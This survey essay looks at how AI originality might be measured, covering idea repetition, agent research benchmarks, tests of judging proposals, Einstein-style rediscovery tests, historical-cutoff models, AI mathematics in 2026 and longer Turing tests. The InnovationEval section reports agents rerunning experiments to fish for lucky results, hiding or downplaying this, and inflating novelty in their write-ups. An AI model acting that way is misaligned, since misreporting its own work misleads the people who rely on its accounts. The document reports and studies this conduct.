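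### One fresh answer, many times over

Reviewers who score ideas one at a time can also miss repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 123 of the 750 answers included a pickpocket, sometimes as one of several suggestions. A judge who saw only one of these answers might find the metaphor fairly inventive, not knowing that 122 others used the same idea.

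The title refers to *Artificial Hivemind*, an earlier study in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to 25 models and took 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

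When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers to the request for a metaphor about time, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

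Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the answers from 43 models in the original project and found only one large group. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. In their own sample of newer models, 80.5% of the answers included a river, so two answers picked at random would both include one about 65% of the time. The remaining answers used many less common comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher.

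They measured this variety with an "effective number" of comparisons:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use comparison i. Two equally common comparisons give an effective number of 2, and ten give 10. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, slightly less variety than an even split between two metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues have a more serious objection to the similarity scores. Two answers to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. When the team compared pairs of such answers, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the team identified the ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8. The models are therefore repeating themselves, but less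 than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggests.

Neither study measured how much people repeat one another. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people asked today might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from LLMs. Time was also an unusually bad subject, with answers among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

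Better instructions help somewhat. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most LLMs would say, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

A test of originality has to compare many machine answers, taken as a set, with many answers from people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does this for science by comparing the whole spread of LLM research ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers. Repetition also matters in practice. If a thousand laboratories each ask a model for a promising project, each may get a reasonable answer, but many may end up doing the same experiment.

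### Agents that have to make an idea work

A finished result gives judges more evidence than a description does. Epoch AI, the group that tried to automate its own staff's work, built a test called InnovationEval around a recent paper's training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent their own training method. Each model had no internet access and got 3,000 hours of time on a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models.

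The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieves:

share = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

For example, if the baseline method solved 50 problems and SDPO solved 60, a method that solved 53.5 would score 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% on a generous reading, but 15% after Epoch counted only legitimate gains and adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

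Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments in the hope of getting a better result by luck. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A reader who relied on the write-ups would have greatly overrated the research, just as the reviewers in 2024 overrated the LLM's descriptions.

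A score of 15% is weak evidence that agents are worse than typical researchers, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. Most people who set out to invent a training method don't come up with one as good. To compare agents with typical researchers, Epoch would have to give several human teams the same computing budget and vague assignment.

The follow-up tests included GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had evidently learned about SDPO in training. It based its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not get the method's full benefit even when given the text of the paper. Because these agents already had the idea, Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck.

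In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each paper's main question to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and "unambiguously rejected" both, according to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The recurring problems they list include uncreative responses and poor judgement about what is good enough to publish.

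The reviewers knew these questions better than almost anyone, so they could easily spot a shallow answer. But they had also spent months on their own approach and may have been hard on a different one. Two papers are also a very small sample. However, NeurIPS committees disagreed mostly about borderline papers, and nobody seems to have considered these two borderline.

Agents have done much better when they could measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults to fix in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so an agent could propose a training method, test it, check the score and try again.

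The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. Agents that can see a score may learn to exploit it, so the team also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements persisted.

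This is strong evidence that agents can produce useful methods, but the comparison with people is uneven. The 20% is an average over the ideas people proposed, whereas the agents reached 85% by repeated testing. It would be fairer to let the 28 researchers revise their ideas after seeing the scores too, though they would take much longer, and speed is an advantage of the agents. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine agents look for a way to train a model without correct labels so that it did as well as one trained with them. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

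This kind of success doesn't require a very original idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access compete to make a model's training more efficient. Some models did far better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked resembled ones already in the literature. Much human research also combines known methods, so the results shouldn't be dismissed, but they do mean that an agent can get a high score on a measurable problem through persistence and a good knowledge of the field.

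### Can models pick the good ideas?

Researchers with more ideas than time have to choose which to pursue before seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make such choices. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the labels that the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. A model reads both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

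Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them on about 55 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had any skill at this task.

A low score doesn't prove bad judgement either, because the labels record which projects experts preferred, not which turned out well. After the Stanford sequel, we can't assume the two match. A model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally be right and still lose points on TASTE. Even the 77% probably makes the experts look better than they are, since the team had removed the cases they were less sure about.

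Models also seem to have trouble telling good finished papers from bad ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, an automated reviewer gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The gap for human reviewers was 1.52 points. This comparison favors the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted, so those scores were bound to show a gap. A second group of human reviewers would be a fairer comparison, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that their gap would be smaller.

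### Producing, choosing or measuring

If models simply had poor judgement, they should also choose their next experiments badly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from programming skill. A model designs experiments on a fixed research problem, a second program runs them and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The score compares how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2.

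On eight problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 relative to the best human attempt at each, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. So a current model can choose experiments at least as well as good researchers when someone has already picked the problem and each experiment returns a result. In TASTE, by contrast, a model has no score to improve and no chance to learn from a wrong choice.

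Agents therefore have trouble mostly when they must choose in advance. An agent that can try fifty methods and keep the best doesn't need to know beforehand which will work. Chen's agents could do this because they could test each method quickly and fairly reliably on the benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an interesting answer, and they did this badly.

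InnovationEval fits this explanation less well. Its agents had a score to improve and plenty of computing power, yet they found nothing close to SDPO. They could not search as freely because each training run took a lot of computing and gave noisy results, but they also relied heavily on existing methods. Together with the narrow range of answers that Jiang and Schaeffer found, this suggests that models also fall short in producing ideas, at least ones that differ greatly from what they have read. This evidence is weaker because it rests on one training method and on metaphors that were not compared with human ones.

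Poor measurement makes it hard to tell how large both weaknesses are, and may also help to cause them. Developers can train a model to find methods that raise a benchmark score, but to train it to recognise a promising proposal they need many examples of how proposals turned out. The 43 projects in the Stanford sequel produced only 43 such examples and took more than 4,300 hours, over two years' work for one person. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of carrying out an idea, and feeding real results back into the next round of ideas. If agents could do the engineering unaided, collecting examples would take far less human work, though someone would still have to check for reruns and inflated claims. This would work best for ideas that an experiment can settle within days, and would help little with a theory whose value takes other scientists decades to work out.

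## Would a scientific breakthrough settle the question?

Several people have proposed testing whether a machine could independently rediscover a famous theory, such as general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory that gravity is a curving of space and time. Scientists have already established the value of such a theory, so the test wouldn't need a panel of reviewers to judge whether it was a good idea.

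### Putting a machine in Einstein's place

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal in a discussion at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and he called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". He thought it was clear that current systems would fail and that success was a few years away. Huxiu's *Give AI the World of 1901* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses another version of his test, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of how space and time look to observers moving at constant speeds.

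The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. In 1907 Einstein realized that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life. He published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in a review article soon afterwards, and used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A machine trained on everything up to 1911 could read both, but it would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until November 1915. A cutoff of 1906 would make the test much harder, because the machine would also have to come up with the idea of equivalence itself.

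In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a fuller procedure, which they called the Einstein Test. It has four steps:

1. The developers give the testing team a description of the system's design and of how they train it.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It collects everything people knew before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but has no other source of knowledge.
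3. The testers point the system to the problem scientists faced at the time, such as the odd behaviour of light, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If it asks for one that wasn't, it can design its own approach, and the experts have to get the experiment done.

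The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. A forward-looking version gives a system everything people know today and requires it to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. The five researchers hope that success on the historical version would predict success on the forward-looking one.

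They regard the pass mark as clear, but special relativity shows that it isn't. One of the theory's central equations gives the time t′ that a moving observer assigns to an event:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the event's time and position for an observer at rest, v is the speed of the moving observer and c is the speed of light. For a spaceship travelling at 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so the ship's clock advances 8 years while clocks on Earth advance 10. Hendrik Lorentz had published essentially the same equations in 1904, so they would be in the machine's training data. Lorentz and Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a mathematical convenience. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes Einstein's radical step as treating t′ as simply time.

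A machine that copied out Lorentz's equations would have something formally equivalent to much of Einstein's theory without having made his discovery. To tell copying from discovery, the examiners would have to judge the machine's explanation, so the grading would still be open-ended.

### Why David Deutsch wants the story

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posed a hypothetical to David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing. Suppose a future model solved quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Altman asked whether this would be convincing, and Deutsch agreed that it would.

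The story matters to Deutsch because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows when someone notices a problem, guesses at an explanation and then criticises the guess. A correct theory alone doesn't show that any of this happened. A program might have found it by trying millions of equations, or taken most of it from a forgotten paper. If the program can explain what was wrong with the existing theories, which ideas it dropped and why, there is some reason to think it understood the problem.

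However, LLMs are very good at producing plausible stories, and the agents in InnovationEval played down their reruns when they wrote up their research. People's accounts of their own discoveries aren't fully reliable either. Historians of relativity don't depend on Einstein's memory because they have his "Zurich Notebook" of 1912–13, in which he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the right ones and mistakenly rejected them. For a machine, the equivalent evidence would be its working notes and a record of everything it had read.

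A theory of quantum gravity would also be hard to grade. Within four years of Einstein's final equations, astronomers confirmed that the sun bends starlight, but the effects that would distinguish theories of quantum gravity are mostly far too small for any planned experiment to detect. Physicists have argued for decades about string theory, one of the candidates. Even if a machine produced the right theory, Deutsch and everyone else might have to wait for evidence that it was right.

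### Keeping the answer out

The historical version has no such delay, but every current LLM has been trained on many texts about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that a model told to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier still uses later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Another approach is to disguise the problem. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turn well-known discoveries into puzzles without the technical vocabulary, so that a model can't recognize them by name. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters read about five pairs of rival theories, three from history and two invented, and had to say which theory in each pair reinterpreted the facts in a new way. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names and 48% when it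 saw substitutes. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems mostly to have remembered which theory won.

The exception was Einstein against Lorentz, which the model got right every time even without the names. It may have judged that case on its merits, but more likely it recognised the episode from the familiar physics. Disguising a case is least likely to work for the well-known discoveries that people most want to use as tests.

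The remaining option is to train a new model only on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, did this with text from before 1900 and called the project Machina Mirabilis. *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes how Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Faint violet light can do this when bright red light can't, which makes little sense if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in separate packets of energy.

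The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop this further. Most of its other answers failed, and only imitated the style of old physics books. It didn't get to general relativity even after Hla told it about Einstein's elevator, a thought experiment in which someone in a closed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upwards.

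The hit is also hard to interpret. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues point out in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) that Hla's model, which they list as GPT-1900, learned to answer questions from examples written by a modern LLM. Those examples may have taught it some modern physics. And if a model produces many answers and a reader who knows what was later discovered picks out the best one, some of the insight is the reader's.

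### Measuring the leaks

The largest of these historical models is Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It dated his presidency from 1933 to 1937, although he served until 1945, so it may have learned this from something published during his first term. Zhang Jiaxin reports that it could also answer some questions about the 1950s.

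Later knowledge gets into collections of old texts through new prefaces, editors' footnotes and wrong dates in library records. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 that gained a new preface in 1960. Levine's team used a program to detect such material, but it missed some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations.

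Even scanning old texts can cause problems. Modern AI programs transcribe old print well but sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues used older software. In their tests, a model trained on that software's raw output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage in several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Their first method is to see how much a description of an event surprises a model:

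surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a model assigns a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, the surprise is 0.8 bits per byte; at 2⁻¹²⁰, it is 1.2. For the historical models, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed flat. This shows that the cutoffs largely worked, but an average over many events can hide a few that leaked into the training data.

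The second method is to ask a model about 1,744 events, one by one. Under the strict rule, it has to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The loose rule doesn't require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / loose) | Later events recalled (strict / loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
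| TypewriterLM, best version on the strict rule | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The last row shows why these small figures understate the problem. TimeCapsuleLLM appears to contain no information about the future because it retains almost none about the past either. A stronger model trained on the same text would retain more of the leaked information, and Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models grow.

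Two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to journals that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year of each journal's first volume, so later volumes got through the filter. This mistake is worrying for an Einstein test because scientific journals run for decades. The field equations of general relativity fit on one line, and a single volume from the 1920s could contain them along with an explanation.

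### What a weak model's failure shows

Hla's results show that a small model doesn't produce modern physics even when given some of the right facts and the elevator thought experiment. But a similar model trained on modern text couldn't do difficult physics either. Talkie-1930 scored 56% on a set of easy school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was trained on modern text and has about an eighth as many parameters, scored 51%, and nobody would have expected it to derive modern physics. So these failures are almost no evidence of what a system as capable as GPT-6 Astra would do if its training text contained nothing about Einstein.

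The historical models can go slightly beyond what they have read. Levine and colleagues showed theirs a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved only very simple ones. In the best case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far simpler than discovering relativity, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

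There may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a much better model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less. Both Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned mainly from English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German. Einstein needed only a tiny fraction of this much text. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, needing so much more is a weakness of LLMs, but it is not the same as being unable to have new ideas.

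### Can a language model jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that more text wouldn't help, because LLMs lack a kind of reasoning that Einstein needed. He distinguishes three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule. If metal expands when heated, then a heated metal rod has expanded. Induction finds the rule from many heated rods. Abduction guesses at a cause for something puzzling, as when the owner of a pendulum clock that runs slow every summer suspects that heat has lengthened the pendulum.

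In Zahavy's account, induction could not have led to general relativity because Newton's theory already fit almost all the data. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A machine that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction could not have led to the theory either, because it needs premises, and Einstein had to invent his. He did so by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel. Zahavy thinks an LLM can't make this jump from experience to new premises, because it has only words and no experience of falling. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in.

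Zahavy grants that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. A model with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would already have the most important one, so by this argument it might pass his test without being able to jump. Hla's model had Einstein's elevator thought experiment and still failed, but this isn't evidence for Zahavy's view, because the model got stuck at the stage he thinks an LLM could handle.

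An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues further supports the argument. They trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planets, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model learned something about the orbits but did not find the law. It produced a different, wrong law for each planetary system. It could fit the data without identifying a single cause behind all of it.

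But that was a specialised model of orbits, while Zahavy's claim is about LLMs, which he calls "structurally incapable" of the jump. Besides data, Einstein had a contradiction to work on. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. In the full text of *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy accepts that an AI could plausibly spot such a contradiction, but doubts that it could find the right way to resolve it.

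The claim about the body is also less certain than it seems. Turney showed that statistics from text were enough to answer French's questions about invented words, which French had thought required human experience. People have written a lot about falling, so a model might learn what it needs from their writing. Whether it can has to be tested. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) calls the ability of LLMs to infer hidden explanations "poorly understood".

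Zahavy himself treats the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction, but he thought they left out learning by acting. ARC-AGI-3, which came out two months after his paper, includes it, and GPT-6 Astra has since outperformed people on that test. Its games are far simpler than the physical world, but a system that can do this isn't incapable of abduction in general.

### The mathematics of 2026

Zahavy's argument is mainly about physics, but he believes mathematics needs jumps too. Finding a hard proof often takes more than deduction, because it depends on an idea that appears in neither the axioms nor the conjecture, such as a new kind of object or an unexpected link between two fields. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, so we can ask whether they had ideas of this sort.

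In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang Jiaxin, he said that the system had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions as well as searching through cases. He added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and that the result did not come out of nowhere as Einstein's did.

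The matrix multiplication result is probably better evidence of a new idea. Multiplying two matrices, here square tables of numbers with n rows, takes about n³ steps by the school method. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and later work lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps, a method with an exponent of 2.37 takes about three billion, and the new method takes one billion.

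The October method could be a clever extension of fifty years of similar work. The November proof is harder to explain that way. Nobody had proved that the exponent was above 2, so the known techniques, at least as people had used them, were not enough. Most specialists also did not expect this answer, and a model that only repeated their opinion would have kept trying to reach 2.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, rules for moving the points of a space in a regular way. When a ball rotates, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must also have some smaller part of the space whose points stay within that part. *Has an Artificial Intelligence Solved the Invariant Subspace Problem?* (December 2026), on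 the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the five-page paper, which is signed by the model Claude. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such part.

Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators like this for other kinds of space in the 1970s and 1980s, so the general strategy was not new. But specialists had known about their work for decades without managing to do the same for this space. Five pages leave little room for a new theory, but they are enough for a new idea, since even the one Einstein called his happiest thought can be stated in a sentence.

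The novelty of the ideas is hard to establish more exactly than this. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify whether an LLM's findings are new when its training data are secret and impossible to search. This is a fair objection to claims of complete originality, but it matters less for these theorems, because a published proof of any of them would have been famous. A model could only have found pieces of a proof in its training data, and human mathematicians also build proofs from pieces they have read.

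People chose all of these problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and it had been on mathematicians' lists of the most important open problems for over a century before someone proved it with AI in November 2026. In 1907, by contrast, Einstein was writing a review of special relativity commissioned by the physicist Johannes Stark when he noticed that gravity didn't fit the theory. Nobody had asked him for a new theory of gravity. Huxiu's commentary lists the ability to find such problems among the things AI still lacks, since its research goals come from outside and it isn't dissatisfied with an untidy theory.

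The mathematics of 2026 makes it hard to argue that LLMs can only rearrange what they have read in obvious ways. It doesn't show whether they can recognise, unprompted, that a successful theory needs replacing. The Einstein Test wouldn't show this either, because its third step points the machine to the problem.

### Most physicists would fail

Failing a test that requires discovering general relativity wouldn't show a lack of general intelligence, because hardly anyone could pass it. Thousands of trained physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein, and only he found the theory, with the mathematician David Hilbert close behind him at the end. Even Einstein might not have passed reliably, since he lost two years to a mistake about weak gravitational fields.

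Hassabis can reply that he is asking about the human brain, not the average person. He wants a system that can do everything that people have done with "this brain architecture", and Einstein's brain had that architecture too. This definition is consistent, but it compares one machine with the best work of the whole species. It also makes the number of attempts the machine should get hard to decide. Humanity had thousands of physicists, so it may be fair to run thousands of copies. But with more copies, one is more likely to stumble on the answer, and someone has to recognise it among the rest.

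Passing the test wouldn't prove that a machine had broad abilities either. Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. A general model that discovered relativity from old books would be a much better candidate for having broad abilities, because it would have to read, calculate and argue. Even then, its other abilities would need separate tests. In the month when someone used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

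### Who made the discovery?

A breakthrough is evidence about a machine only if the machine made it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked proof that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

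The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. They too had relied heavily on AI, as Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

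A proof checker can confirm these theorems but can't show where the method came from. If OpenAI's account is right, its agents found a way through one of the hardest problems in mathematics. If Buckmaster's is right, people had the main idea and the agents carried it out, which is still impressive but much closer to what Zahavy expected of LLMs. The September theorem is the same in both cases. For the November proof, it may be impossible to trace exactly where the method came from, because two people and a model passed ideas back and forth for weeks or months.

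Human discoveries have similar histories. Einstein needed Grossmann's mathematics, and historians have argued about how much he and Hilbert owed each other in November 1915, though they at least have dated letters and notebooks to study. To settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders would need OpenAI's records of which agent first proposed the method and what it had read by then. A machine trained only on text from before 1911 could not have been given the answer by a colleague, but its makers would have to show that the training data included no later journals.

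## Would a much longer conversation be a better test?

An interrogator who doubts a witness can ask another question. Five minutes leaves time for only a few follow-ups, but over two hours a witness has to remember what both sides have said, keep its opinions and life story consistent, learn from the interrogator and sometimes raise new topics. A conversation that long also rules out Block's table of stored replies.

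Suppose each question has a 2% chance of exposing the machine. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games had about eleven turns with each witness, and the machine would go undetected through that many 80% of the time. A two-hour interview at the same pace would have 88 turns, which would reduce that to 17%. This assumes that the machine has weaknesses left to find and that the interrogator keeps looking for them. An interrogator who only made small talk might learn little more in two hours than in five minutes.

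### A bet for 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of any experiment so far:

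1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor each get a seat on the committee or name someone to fill it, and together they pick the third member.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all.
3. The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and may invent their life histories.
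4. Each judge labels each of the four as human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

The computer passes only if it meets both of the last two conditions. Suppose the three judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, the first foil 4, 4 and 4, the second foil 3, 1 and 2, and the third foil 1, 2 and 1. The computer's median rank is 3 and the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, so the computer meets the ranking condition.

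With only three judges, luck matters a lot. A machine with a one-in-three chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of them in 26% of trials. Kurzweil's rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. This machine would have a 59% chance of fooling at least two judges in at least one of three trials, although the ranking condition would make a full pass less likely. More trials would give a more reliable result, but three already take 72 hours of interviews, while all 1,023 of Jones and Bergen's short games took at most 85 hours.

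In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor stressed that judges may raise any subject within human experience. Kurzweil has not tried to win on a technicality. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected Eugene Goostman's supposed pass and expected a long period of dubious claims. On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he doubted that even a fifteen-minute conversation would be enough.

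### Two hours with experts

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, uses a two-hour test in its questions about AGI. In one version, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. To count as general AI in that question, a system must also meet other requirements, including having robotic abilities.

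Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes a stricter version. The judges and the human witnesses must all be experts on current AI and the ways it fails, and they all try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, it only has to seem more human than one of them to half the judges. This pass mark is lower than in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, but the judges should be much harder to fool.

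In October 2025, the 175 forecasters on this question expected a pass in May 2029 and gave it about a one-in-four chance before 9 November 2026. For the bet, 525 forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass at 85%. A month later, traders on the play-money market Manifold put it at 52%, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Models have improved a lot since then, so these forecasts may be out of date.

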